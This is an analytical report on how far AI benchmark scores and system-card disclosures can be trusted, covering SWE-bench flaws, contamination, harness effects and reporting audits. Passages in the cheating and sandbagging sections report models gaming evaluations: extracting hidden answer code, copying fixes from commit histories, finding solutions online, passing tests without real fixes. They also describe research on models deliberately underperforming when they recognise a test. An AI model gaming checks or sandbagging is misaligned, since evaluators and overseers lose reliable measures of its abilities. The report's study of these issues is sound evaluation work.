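Anthropic uses the benchmark in two places in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The section on general capabilities lists the model's score on all 500 tasks beside the scores of rival models, mainly showing customers how good the model is at coding. The section on dangerous capabilities covers only the 45 tasks that the 2024 reviewers thought would take more than an hour. Anthropic uses this subset to check whether a model can do a wide range of software work that takes people two to eight hours. It treats that ability as a checkpoint on the way to automated AI research. OpenAI also tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its safety framework.

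| Model and prompt | Tasks | Attempts per task | Solved | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard prompt | 500 | 25 | 80.84% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, longer prompt | 500 | Not stated | 81.4% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard prompt | 500 | 10 or 25 | 79.6% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, longer prompt | 500 | Not stated | 80.2% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, hard subset | 45 | 10 | 21.24 tasks (47.2%) | More than 22.5 tasks |
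| Claude Sonnet 4.6, hard subset | 45 | 10 | 21.7 tasks (48.2%) | More than 22.5 tasks |

Some of the attempt counts are doubtful. In the Sonnet card, Anthropic gives the number of attempts per task on the full set as both 10 and 25. The average of 21.24 can't come from ten attempts, because it would then have only one decimal place. It could come from 25, so Anthropic may have reused the attempts behind Opus 4.6's score on the full set.

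The longer prompt includes instructions to use tools as much as possible, write its own tests first and look for the root cause of the problem. It raised each model's score by only about 0.6 points, but that was enough to move Opus 4.6 from just behind Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9%, to just ahead of it. The longer prompt might have helped Opus 4.5 as well. Brand and Denain report that a custom harness made a much larger difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its score from 62.3% to 70.2%.

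According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks. The best score six months before OpenAI's audit was 74.9%, almost certainly GPT-5's. If so, GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks could be anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, depending on how it did on the other 23. The full score is probably near 74.9%, since Epoch AI estimates that leaving out 16 tasks changes GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

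The hard subset is easier than the work it represents, because only three of the 500 tasks have estimates above four hours and nearly all of the subset falls between one and four hours. The estimates are also rough. Brand and Denain describe a small METR trial in which engineers fixed four tasks rated at under 15 minutes, and two took more than an hour. A model that passed Anthropic's threshold would not have shown that it could do a full day's work. Failing the threshold would be more informative, but only if the tests are fair.

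### What OpenAI's reviewers found

OpenAI began to doubt SWE-bench Verified when the best score rose by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaws they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

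| Reviewers' finding | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the issue doesn't mention | 49 | The tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never gives |
| Tests check for extra behaviour | 26 | The original fix solved three problems; the issue describes one, but the tests cover all three |
| Other flaws | 7 | |
| No material flaw reported | 56 | |

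OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 often failed. Unfair tests are one of the main reasons a strong model fails, so the 59.4% flaw rate among these tasks does not apply to the whole benchmark. Since o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, few of them can have tests that reject correct fixes, unless o3 had memorised the expected answers. The audit supports a minimum of 82 flawed tasks out of 500, or 16.4%.

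An audit that starts from failures will mostly miss the opposite flaw, tests so lax that they accept bad fixes. There is some evidence that passing the tests is too low a standard. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed fixes by five AI models and would have rejected many that had passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The review covered only 95 of the 500 tasks. Maintainers may also reject a working fix because of its style, so the rejected fixes were not necessarily all broken.

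### What the flaws mean for scores near the top

If passing any of the 82 flawed tasks requires inside knowledge, a model without it can pass at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%. The four models that Anthropic listed between 79.6% and 80.9% in February would then be 14 to 20 tasks below that limit.

Models have since scored above 83.6%, so it can't be a strict limit. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly scored 93.9%, which would mean it passed more than 50 of the 82 flawed tasks even if it solved every sound one. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. A model could solve such a task by remembering the original fix or by guessing well. "get_annotation" is a natural name for a function that gets annotations, and a model that follows a project's naming conventions will sometimes choose the name the tests use. OpenAI's reviewers may also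 have been too quick to call some tasks impossible.

However models pass the flawed tasks, those tasks can decide a ranking, as these invented results show:

| | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks solved, out of 418 | 390 (93.3%) | 380 (90.9%) |
| Flawed tasks passed, out of 82 | 8 | 24 |
| Published score | 79.6% | 80.8% |

Model H is better at the tasks with fair tests, but Model J gets the higher score because it passes 16 more of the flawed ones. The flawed tasks are worth 16.4 points in total, while the four real models were only 1.3 points apart. The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 passed are worth 6.2 points by themselves, if it passed them all in the same run. At these scores, chance alone makes a gap of less than about five points unreliable, and the flawed tasks add an error that more attempts can't reduce.

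The hard subset may be worse affected, because OpenAI found the flaws among tasks that a model failed, and models tend to fail the longest tasks. If 23 of the 45 tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately pass Anthropic's threshold. At the audit's rate, 27 would be impossible. The real number is probably lower, because Opus 4.6 solved about 21 on average, and Anthropic calls the 45 tasks "valid", which suggests that it had screened them in some way. Still, unfair tests, like chance, are a reason not to read much into a narrow miss on this subset. The miss had little practical effect, because Anthropic had already put in place the security that its policy requires at that checkpoint.

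### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI saw an early sign of contamination in one of the 31 tasks. Its tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1, and decided to include it because hidden tests might check for it.

OpenAI then looked for contamination across the whole benchmark. It had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers and could change its approach as it went, while another model judged how much new information each reply contained. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the old code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new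 rule for valid usernames from one Django fix after GPT-5 gave it only the task's ID.

This is convincing evidence that each model had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model recalled, so we can't tell which model gained most, or by how many points. OpenAI also reports evidence that models do better on problems they have seen. That may partly be because well-known problems with simple fixes are probably both easier to remember and easier to solve.

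The fixes are now part of Django and the other projects, so a model that trained on recent versions of that software has trained on them, even if it never trained on the benchmark itself. A developer can't prevent this just by removing the benchmark's files from the training data.

Unfair tests also increase the effect of contamination, because a model is most likely to pass a test that requires an unstated name if it remembers the original fix. Unfair tests make a model look less capable than it is, while memorised answers make it look more capable. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out or to be equally large for every model.

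### SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The data company Scale AI had built it to be harder. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had tested for contamination and found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

OpenAI later audited this test too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, which gave 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

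Some of these flaws make a task too easy because the tests accept an incomplete fix. This was the main problem in about 30 tasks according to the first review and about 69 according to the second. The remaining flawed tasks, about 170 or 180 respectively, could reject a correct solution, which would limit the highest legitimate score to about 77% or 75%. The best published score had already reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier, so models must be passing some tasks that the reviewers considered broken, as with SWE-bench Verified.

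Copying may explain some of those passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings. The company had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Testers can prevent this by deleting all history after the date of the issue and blocking access to the internet, as Epoch AI does when it runs SWE-bench Verified.

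Unfair tests are harder to correct for than differences in harness. CAIS removes those differences by running every model on SWE-bench Pro with the same set-up, but the flawed tasks still count toward the score.

### How far to trust OpenAI's audits

OpenAI audited a test on which its own models compete, when GPT-5.2's 80.0% was slightly behind Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%. It had something to gain from discrediting the test, but a gap of four or five tasks is a weak motive. OpenAI also published evidence of contamination in its own model, and later retracted its advice about SWE-bench Pro. The selection of tasks is a better reason for caution, because OpenAI used only o3's failures to choose which ones to review. The audit would include a flawed task that o3 often failed and a rival's model passed, but would miss one that o3 passed and the rival's model failed. Removing only the flawed tasks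 found this way could therefore favour OpenAI's models.

An earlier outside review by Brand and Denain found a lower rate of flaws. They started with 85 tasks that none of the five best entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved, checked 40, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. From this they estimated that 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed. If 10% were flawed, the most a model could legitimately score would be 90%. OpenAI's rate was 59.4%, even though it checked tasks that one model had solved inconsistently, which one would expect to be flawed less often than tasks that none of the top entries had solved. OpenAI's larger team may have found flaws that Brand and Denain missed, or may have had a lower bar for calling a task flawed.

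Epoch AI's own "Flawed" label does little to settle this, because Epoch AI gives no reason for it and still lists the estimate of 5 to 10% on its page for the benchmark.

The outside evidence on SWE-bench Pro is closer to OpenAI's result. A contributor to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's figures come to 23 to 25% without the tasks that have lax tests, which roughly matches the upper end of that range. The contributor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. By contrast, according to Epoch AI, the makers of the original SWE-bench have repaired many tasks that failed to run properly, but those repairs don't help a model whose correct fix has the wrong function name.

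## Rerunning the same test under controlled conditions

Apart from flawed tasks, scores depend on each company's choice of harness, prompt and budget. A tester can measure the effect of these choices by running one model twice with a single condition changed, or by putting several models through the same procedure. In such experiments, the conditions have changed scores by between less than one point and about 80 points.

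### Refusals

In April 2026, SecureBio compared a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with earlier models on its biology tests. One of these tests, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers laboratory work on viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% of the questions and scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, but both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

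The ranking therefore depends on whether refusals count as wrong answers. If they do, Opus 4 can't score more than 10%, and GPT-5.4 could beat GPT-5.5 only by getting more than 99% of its answers right. GPT-5.5 is then almost certainly ahead of both, though it is behind both on refusal-corrected scores.

Refusal correction has a selection problem. It treats the questions a model answers as a fair sample of the whole test, but models refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and these may be harder or easier than the rest. In this invented example, two equally capable models would each get 90% of routine questions and 40% of dangerous ones right if they answered everything:

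| | Model K refuses nothing | Model L refuses 40 dangerous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions right | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Dangerous questions right | 20 of 50 | 4 of the 10 it answers |
| Score with refusals counted as wrong | 65% | 49% |
| Refusal-corrected score | 65% | 81.7% |

Neither method gives Model L the correct score of 65%. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models answered, but that requires results for each question. For Opus 4, this comparison would also leave less than a tenth of the test, probably the questions that look least dangerous.

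Refusals can also be partial. GPT-5.5 often refused and then gave a partly correct answer anyway. On one planning task in protein design, every run contained a refusal, yet the model still earned points. A refusal-corrected score excludes such runs, so it can leave out help that a user would have received.

The best solution is to test a version of the model that does not refuse. SecureBio reports that the launch version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused one of its tasks, about evading the screening of DNA orders, while the "railfree" version, which lacks learned refusals, set a new record on it. Anthropic saw the same pattern in three tests of weapons-related knowledge: later versions of Claude Opus 4.6 scored badly because they refused, while a version without safety training scored well.

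SecureBio may not have tested the models under the same conditions. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.4's refusals on another SecureBio test included those made by its filters. Some of the 35% may therefore come from a filter rather than the model.

### The harness

The largest measured harness effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a general reasoning test in which models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

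| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The two best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 81 points.

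OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after two changes. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with summaries. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so the contribution of each change is unclear. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support its explanation.

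OpenAI then used 99.9% as Astra's score in its launch announcement. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, press reports, including TNW's own, compared this with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. This comparison exaggerated Astra's lead by putting it at 92 points. Astra is still much better than Sol at these games when both models use the Standard harness, but its lead is 55 points.

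Harness effects on coding tests are usually smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the harness shifted scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a much weaker effect. It ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, and the choice of harness explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded. The choice of model explained 2.7% and the task 32%. These percentages understate the harness's importance. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is at most 0.25, so 0.3% of it corresponds to a typical difference of up to 2.7 points between harnesses, compared with up to 8.2 points between models. All three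 harnesses were general-purpose, which may explain why the effect was smaller than that of moving Claude into Anthropic's own product.

Changing the harness can change how models rank even when its average effect is small. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models rank under different harnesses, on a scale where higher values mean closer agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the second figure is very uncertain, with a range from almost 0 to 0.58. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in three harnesses on investment-banking tasks. The harness had a modest effect on quality, and no harness was consistently best for both models.

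On small tests, chance can look like a harness effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 26.7 points. The test had 15 tasks, so this was a difference of four tasks, and running each task only once introduced noise of about two tasks.

That problem affects the evidence on Cybench. Besides the experiment with extra tools described earlier, two groups tested the same old model. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 4 of the 40 tasks in the original study by Zhang and colleagues, and 8 when Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard reran them. Either the harness or chance could explain the doubling. Even if the eight successes included the original four, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

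### Reasoning effort and token budget

ARC Prize's results also show that the effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness. In the Standard harness, raising Astra's effort from low to max added 45 points. In the Provider Adapter, the lowest and highest scores were only three points apart, partly because the scores were already close to the maximum. More effort did not always help. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. Readers therefore can't correct for different effort settings by adding a fixed number of points.

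The token budget matters most on long tasks. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists results for Cooling Tower, the UK AI Security Institute's seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 0.1 steps with 10 million tokens and 1.4 with 100 million. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget could have concluded that the model had almost no ability at this task.

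Evaluators can avoid choosing a single token budget by reporting progress throughout each run. For a 32-step attack on a corporate network, AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens used, over ten runs per model. Readers can then compare two models at any budget up to 100 million tokens.

Token budgets seem to matter less on shorter coding tasks. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* experiment, a typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as a typical successful one, so a moderate budget would mostly stop runs that were going to fail anyway. But the same budget can allow fewer solutions in one harness than in another. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

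### The prompt

For recent models, rewording a question usually has little effect on the score. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on 198 science questions with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. The longer prompt that Anthropic used on SWE-bench Verified raised the score by only 0.6 points.

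Wording matters more when it changes how a model approaches the task. SecureBio found it could weaken some of GPT-5.5's refusals by presenting a request as harmless. METR believes that prompts and task instructions also affect how often models cheat. If a prompt makes one model refuse less or cheat more but doesn't affect another in that way, it could change their ranking without changing what either can do.

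### How to score cheating

How evaluators treat cheating can matter more than any of these conditions. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

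| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, although all three come from the same runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement, and its tasks can't reliably measure horizons as long as 270 hours.

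Leaving out the cheating attempts creates the same selection problem as leaving out refusals. It left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a model this capable. Counting the attempts as failures assumes the model could not have succeeded honestly, which is often wrong. On BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, Anthropic found 11 questions that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran the questions, the model still got eight right. Eleven web questions are weak evidence about long software tasks, but closing the loophole and rerunning the task is clearly better than guessing what the model would have done.

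Successful cheating has had a smaller effect on the shared benchmarks, at least with the models of 2025. NIST reports that a search of CAISI's test logs showed GPT-5 had found Cybench solutions online three times and o3 once. If all three of GPT-5's cases came from a single run, they would account for 7.5 points of its score. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the problem, which accounts for one point. Attempts were far more common than successes. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, but no guess was correct.

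### Whether models hold back during tests

A model could also score low on purpose, known as sandbagging, if it recognises that it is being tested for dangerous knowledge. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for this on two LAB-Bench subsets, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios.

Anthropic gave the model pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other suggesting real use, and recorded the model's internal activity. The difference between the two recordings gave a pattern associated with awareness of being tested. Anthropic then suppressed this pattern while the model answered the biology questions. It did the same with patterns associated with refusal. As a control, it used unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. Suppressing the patterns for awareness or refusal had no significant effect on accuracy in either subset.

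This is useful evidence against large-scale sandbagging, but the public subsets have only 108 and 33 questions, so a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. The method also didn't remove all awareness. When Anthropic applied it to a contrived blackmail scenario, signs of unspoken awareness became much less common but were still fairly frequent. LAB-Bench also wasn't one of the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic's safety policy required for this model.

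For those required tests, Anthropic compared versions of the model from different stages of training and found eight tasks, out of about 200, on which a later version did clearly worse than an earlier one. Refusals explained three of these. Two others, both about weapons-related knowledge, had no clear explanation, though Anthropic thought harmless variation in behaviour was the likely cause.

### Reported scores and outside reruns

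Some outside testers have rerun shared benchmarks on models whose developers had already published scores. CAISI ran several models on SWE-bench Verified with the same harness and a fixed token budget. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, compares developers' scores on the same benchmark with results from outside harnesses such as OpenHands. The security company Alias Robotics publishes a Cybench ranking that includes Claude Opus 4.6.

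| Model and test | Developer's score | Outside score | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 79%, CAISI | Harness, prompt and token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 77.6%, OpenHands | Harness |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 76.2% | 74.2%, OpenHands | Harness |
| GPT-5 variants, SWE-bench Verified | 80.0% | 72.8%, outside harness | Model version and settings |
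| GPT-5.6 Sol, virology test | 55.5% | About 54%, SecureBio | Probably the question set |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Cybench | 93%, pass@1 on 37 tasks | 73%, pass@3, Alias Robotics | Number of attempts; probably the task set |

Every outside score is lower than the developer's, as one would expect if developers publish results from set-ups that suit their models. The gaps are only 1.5 to 3.3 points, except in the GPT-5 and Cybench rows, where the conditions differed most. Some of these smaller gaps could be due to chance, because with one attempt per task, run-to-run variation alone can give a score near 80% on SWE-bench Verified a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The ranking stayed the same in the one case where two developers' models ran in the same outside harness. Claude Opus 4.5 led Gemini 3 Pro by 4.7 points in the developers' figures and by 3.4 in OpenHands.

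The Cybench result is weak evidence. Alias Robotics sells its own model, which it ranks first with 85%. It reports pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, while Anthropic reports pass@1, which measures success on a single attempt. The real disagreement between them is therefore even larger than 20 points. The percentages Alias Robotics lists are all possible with 33 tasks but not with any other number up to 40, so the company probably left out some of Cybench's 40 tasks. It also ranks Claude Opus 4.7 below the older Opus 4.6, which could mean that refusals lowered the scores.

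Outside testers can match a developer's score when they copy its set-up. CAIS reproduced OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro by using OpenAI's Codex harness. CAISI checked its set-up for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by reproducing the developer's score on a science test. These matches suggest that gaps between reported and rerun scores come mostly from differences in test conditions rather than false reporting.

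But CAISI still rated the model lower than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI's put it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of benchmarks explains at least part of the difference. V4 Pro did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two with non-public tasks. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the result.

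### What a common procedure leaves open

Testers can use the same items, harness, prompt, budget and scoring and may still not be testing the same model. Epoch AI ran open models through several hosting companies and got different scores. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as failures in this experiment. With one host, the reasoning setting never reached the model, so all three levels of effort performed the same. A developer's own interface can also affect scores. MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service test through the company's interface than through the standard one.

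A uniform harness may also suit one model better than another. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a task, so a harness that discards it puts them at a disadvantage. A model that relies more on written notes might be affected much less. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness on the grounds that it gives every developer's model the same information and interface, and that a truly general AI should succeed under those conditions. That is a good reason to use the harness to rank models, but not to rule out a dangerous capability.

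ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them. Epoch AI similarly recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends running the same models in several harnesses and reporting how much the conclusions change. If one model leads in all of them, its lead probably doesn't depend on a favourable harness. If the order changes, a single ranking would be misleading. The main obstacle is cost. A single set of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs, at one effort level in one harness, cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

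## What audits of system cards find missing

Outside testers have come closest to matching a developer's score when they copied its set-up, but they can copy only what the developer discloses. Several groups have checked system cards against lists of what a reader would need to know, and they find that developers often publish a score without saying how many questions or runs it is based on, or how they prompted the model.

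### The STREAM standard

The most detailed checklist for dangerous-capability tests is STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, the test's design and scoring, elicitation, results, baselines, and the developer's conclusions. They revised the drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks about chemical and biological weapons.

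A card earns half a point on a criterion if it includes a stated minimum of information, and a full point if it gives further details. Only information in the card itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. This rule is strict but sensible, because the people tested in that paper may have taken a different version of the test.

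Eight details matter most for comparing scores:

| Detail | Minimum for half a point | Needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Item count | Number of items the developer ran | Size of the full test and how the developer chose a subset |
| Format | Type of answer, such as multiple choice | Any scoring rule that could change the result |
| Departures from the standard method | None | Each change, with a reason |
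| Model version | Whether it matches the released model, and which safeguards were on | If it doesn't match, an estimate of the difference in capability |
| Elicitation | Prompting, sampling, tools and harness | The same in depth, plus temperature and limits on time or tokens |
| Number of runs | None | The number |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or standard error | The interval or error in the text, a table or a labelled graph |
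| Human baseline | Number of people, their qualifications and their scores | Recruitment, uncertainty, and any difference from the model's test |

Only full credit depends on whether a developer reports the number of runs and any departures from the benchmark's recommended setup. A developer could therefore get half a point for naming its answer format without mentioning that the benchmark's makers recommend a different one.

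The total score is also a poor guide to comparability. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests that people mark and those for tests that a model marks, so at most 23 normally apply to one test. Seven of those 23 cover the details in the table. A card that failed all seven could still earn about 70% of the points, so readers who want to compare models need the results for each criterion.

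### The GovAI comparison

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three cards from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three authors work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. For most tests, two analysts separately compared the card with each criterion and recorded their reasons. All three authors then discussed the judgements and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Only one analyst did the first assessment of the Gemini card, though all three reviewed it. Before finalising the results, they invited each company's safety team to object.

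Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more cards, and eight of those were fully met by one or more. No card met the remaining seven, which include giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three cards. Single tests did much worse:

| Card and test | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
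|---|---|---|
| o3, open-ended ProtocolQA | 11 | 20 |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, LAB-Bench subsets (its best result) | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, virology test and WMDP (its best results) | 5 | 19 |

Each developer could improve its system card by including information that others report. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals.

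Omitting the format or harness is more serious than omitting a confidence interval or human baseline, because readers usually can't work out the format or harness from the score. They can estimate a missing confidence interval if they know the score and the number of items. A missing human baseline makes it harder to judge how dangerous a model is, but doesn't affect a comparison between two models.

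Stating the format may not be enough either. OpenAI clearly explained why it had made ProtocolQA open-ended. For the virology test, it named the single-select format but didn't discuss how that might affect the results, and the format may have hidden o3's improvement over o1. In OpenAI's defence, SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

Private tests are even harder to interpret. Anthropic described one in the Claude Opus 4 card as 33 questions about biological weapons. Such questions could require anything from recalling facts to planning. Reed and colleagues argue that readers would learn much more from one example question, redacted if necessary.

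This study probably makes the industry look more open than it was, because it covers three of the most detailed cards available, and some other companies had published too little to assess. Its authors also helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. The cards came out before STREAM existed, so the companies had no chance to follow it.

### Surveys of more companies

Epoch AI's survey of eight developers, by Ho and Berg, covered more companies in less depth. In June 2025 they looked for biology tests that a developer had reported with results and at least a line or two of description. They found none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. xAI published biology results for Grok 4 two months later.

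Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg often couldn't tell what the other tests measured. In one trial, Anthropic compared people who had help from a model with people who had only the internet. The internet group scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant extra risk at five times that score, or 125%. No one could reach that threshold if scores stop at 100%, but Anthropic didn't give the range of possible scores.

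Reed and colleagues have the impression that system cards are becoming more detailed over time, but Ho and Berg note that the biology section for o3 was substantially shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini.

Audits that include 2026 material have mostly covered different questions. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results on all kinds of benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the records they found lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the run, such as the temperature or the maximum output length. They also compared 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none.

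That zero may be partly because contributors to the database copied scores from cards but left out settings that the cards included. Even so, Reuel and colleagues found results from more than one party for only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations did report the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time, although some of those gaps will be due to chance.

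*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) covers other risks, including hacking, by examining selected safety claims that developers made between January 2025 and August 2026. Three of the claims rest on a model never succeeding, but they count different things. The last column gives the highest success rate that each result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, if the attempts or tasks are a fair sample:

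| Developer and model | Result | Success rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 attempts at one task | 26% of attempts |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 reverse-engineering tasks, with 30 attempts each | 53% of such tasks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 hacking challenges, with repeated attempts | 21% of such challenges |

The selected claims from Amazon, xAI and Meta gave no number of attempts or tasks, so a reader can't do this calculation from the claims alone. The number may appear elsewhere in the same document.

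Reporting seems just as sparse for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers. Only one result in the nine documents included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

Broad company ratings are less useful for this purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first and xAI got an F. The grades combine 37 indicators, including governance and preparation for severe failures, so a good grade doesn't show that a company's virology score can be compared with another company's.

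### Checking a card from 2026

A reader can check the same eight details in the biology section of xAI's August 2026 card for Grok 4.6. The section covers the virology test, WMDP, LAB-Bench, open-ended ProtocolQA, BixBench (a test of computational biology) and some in-house tests.

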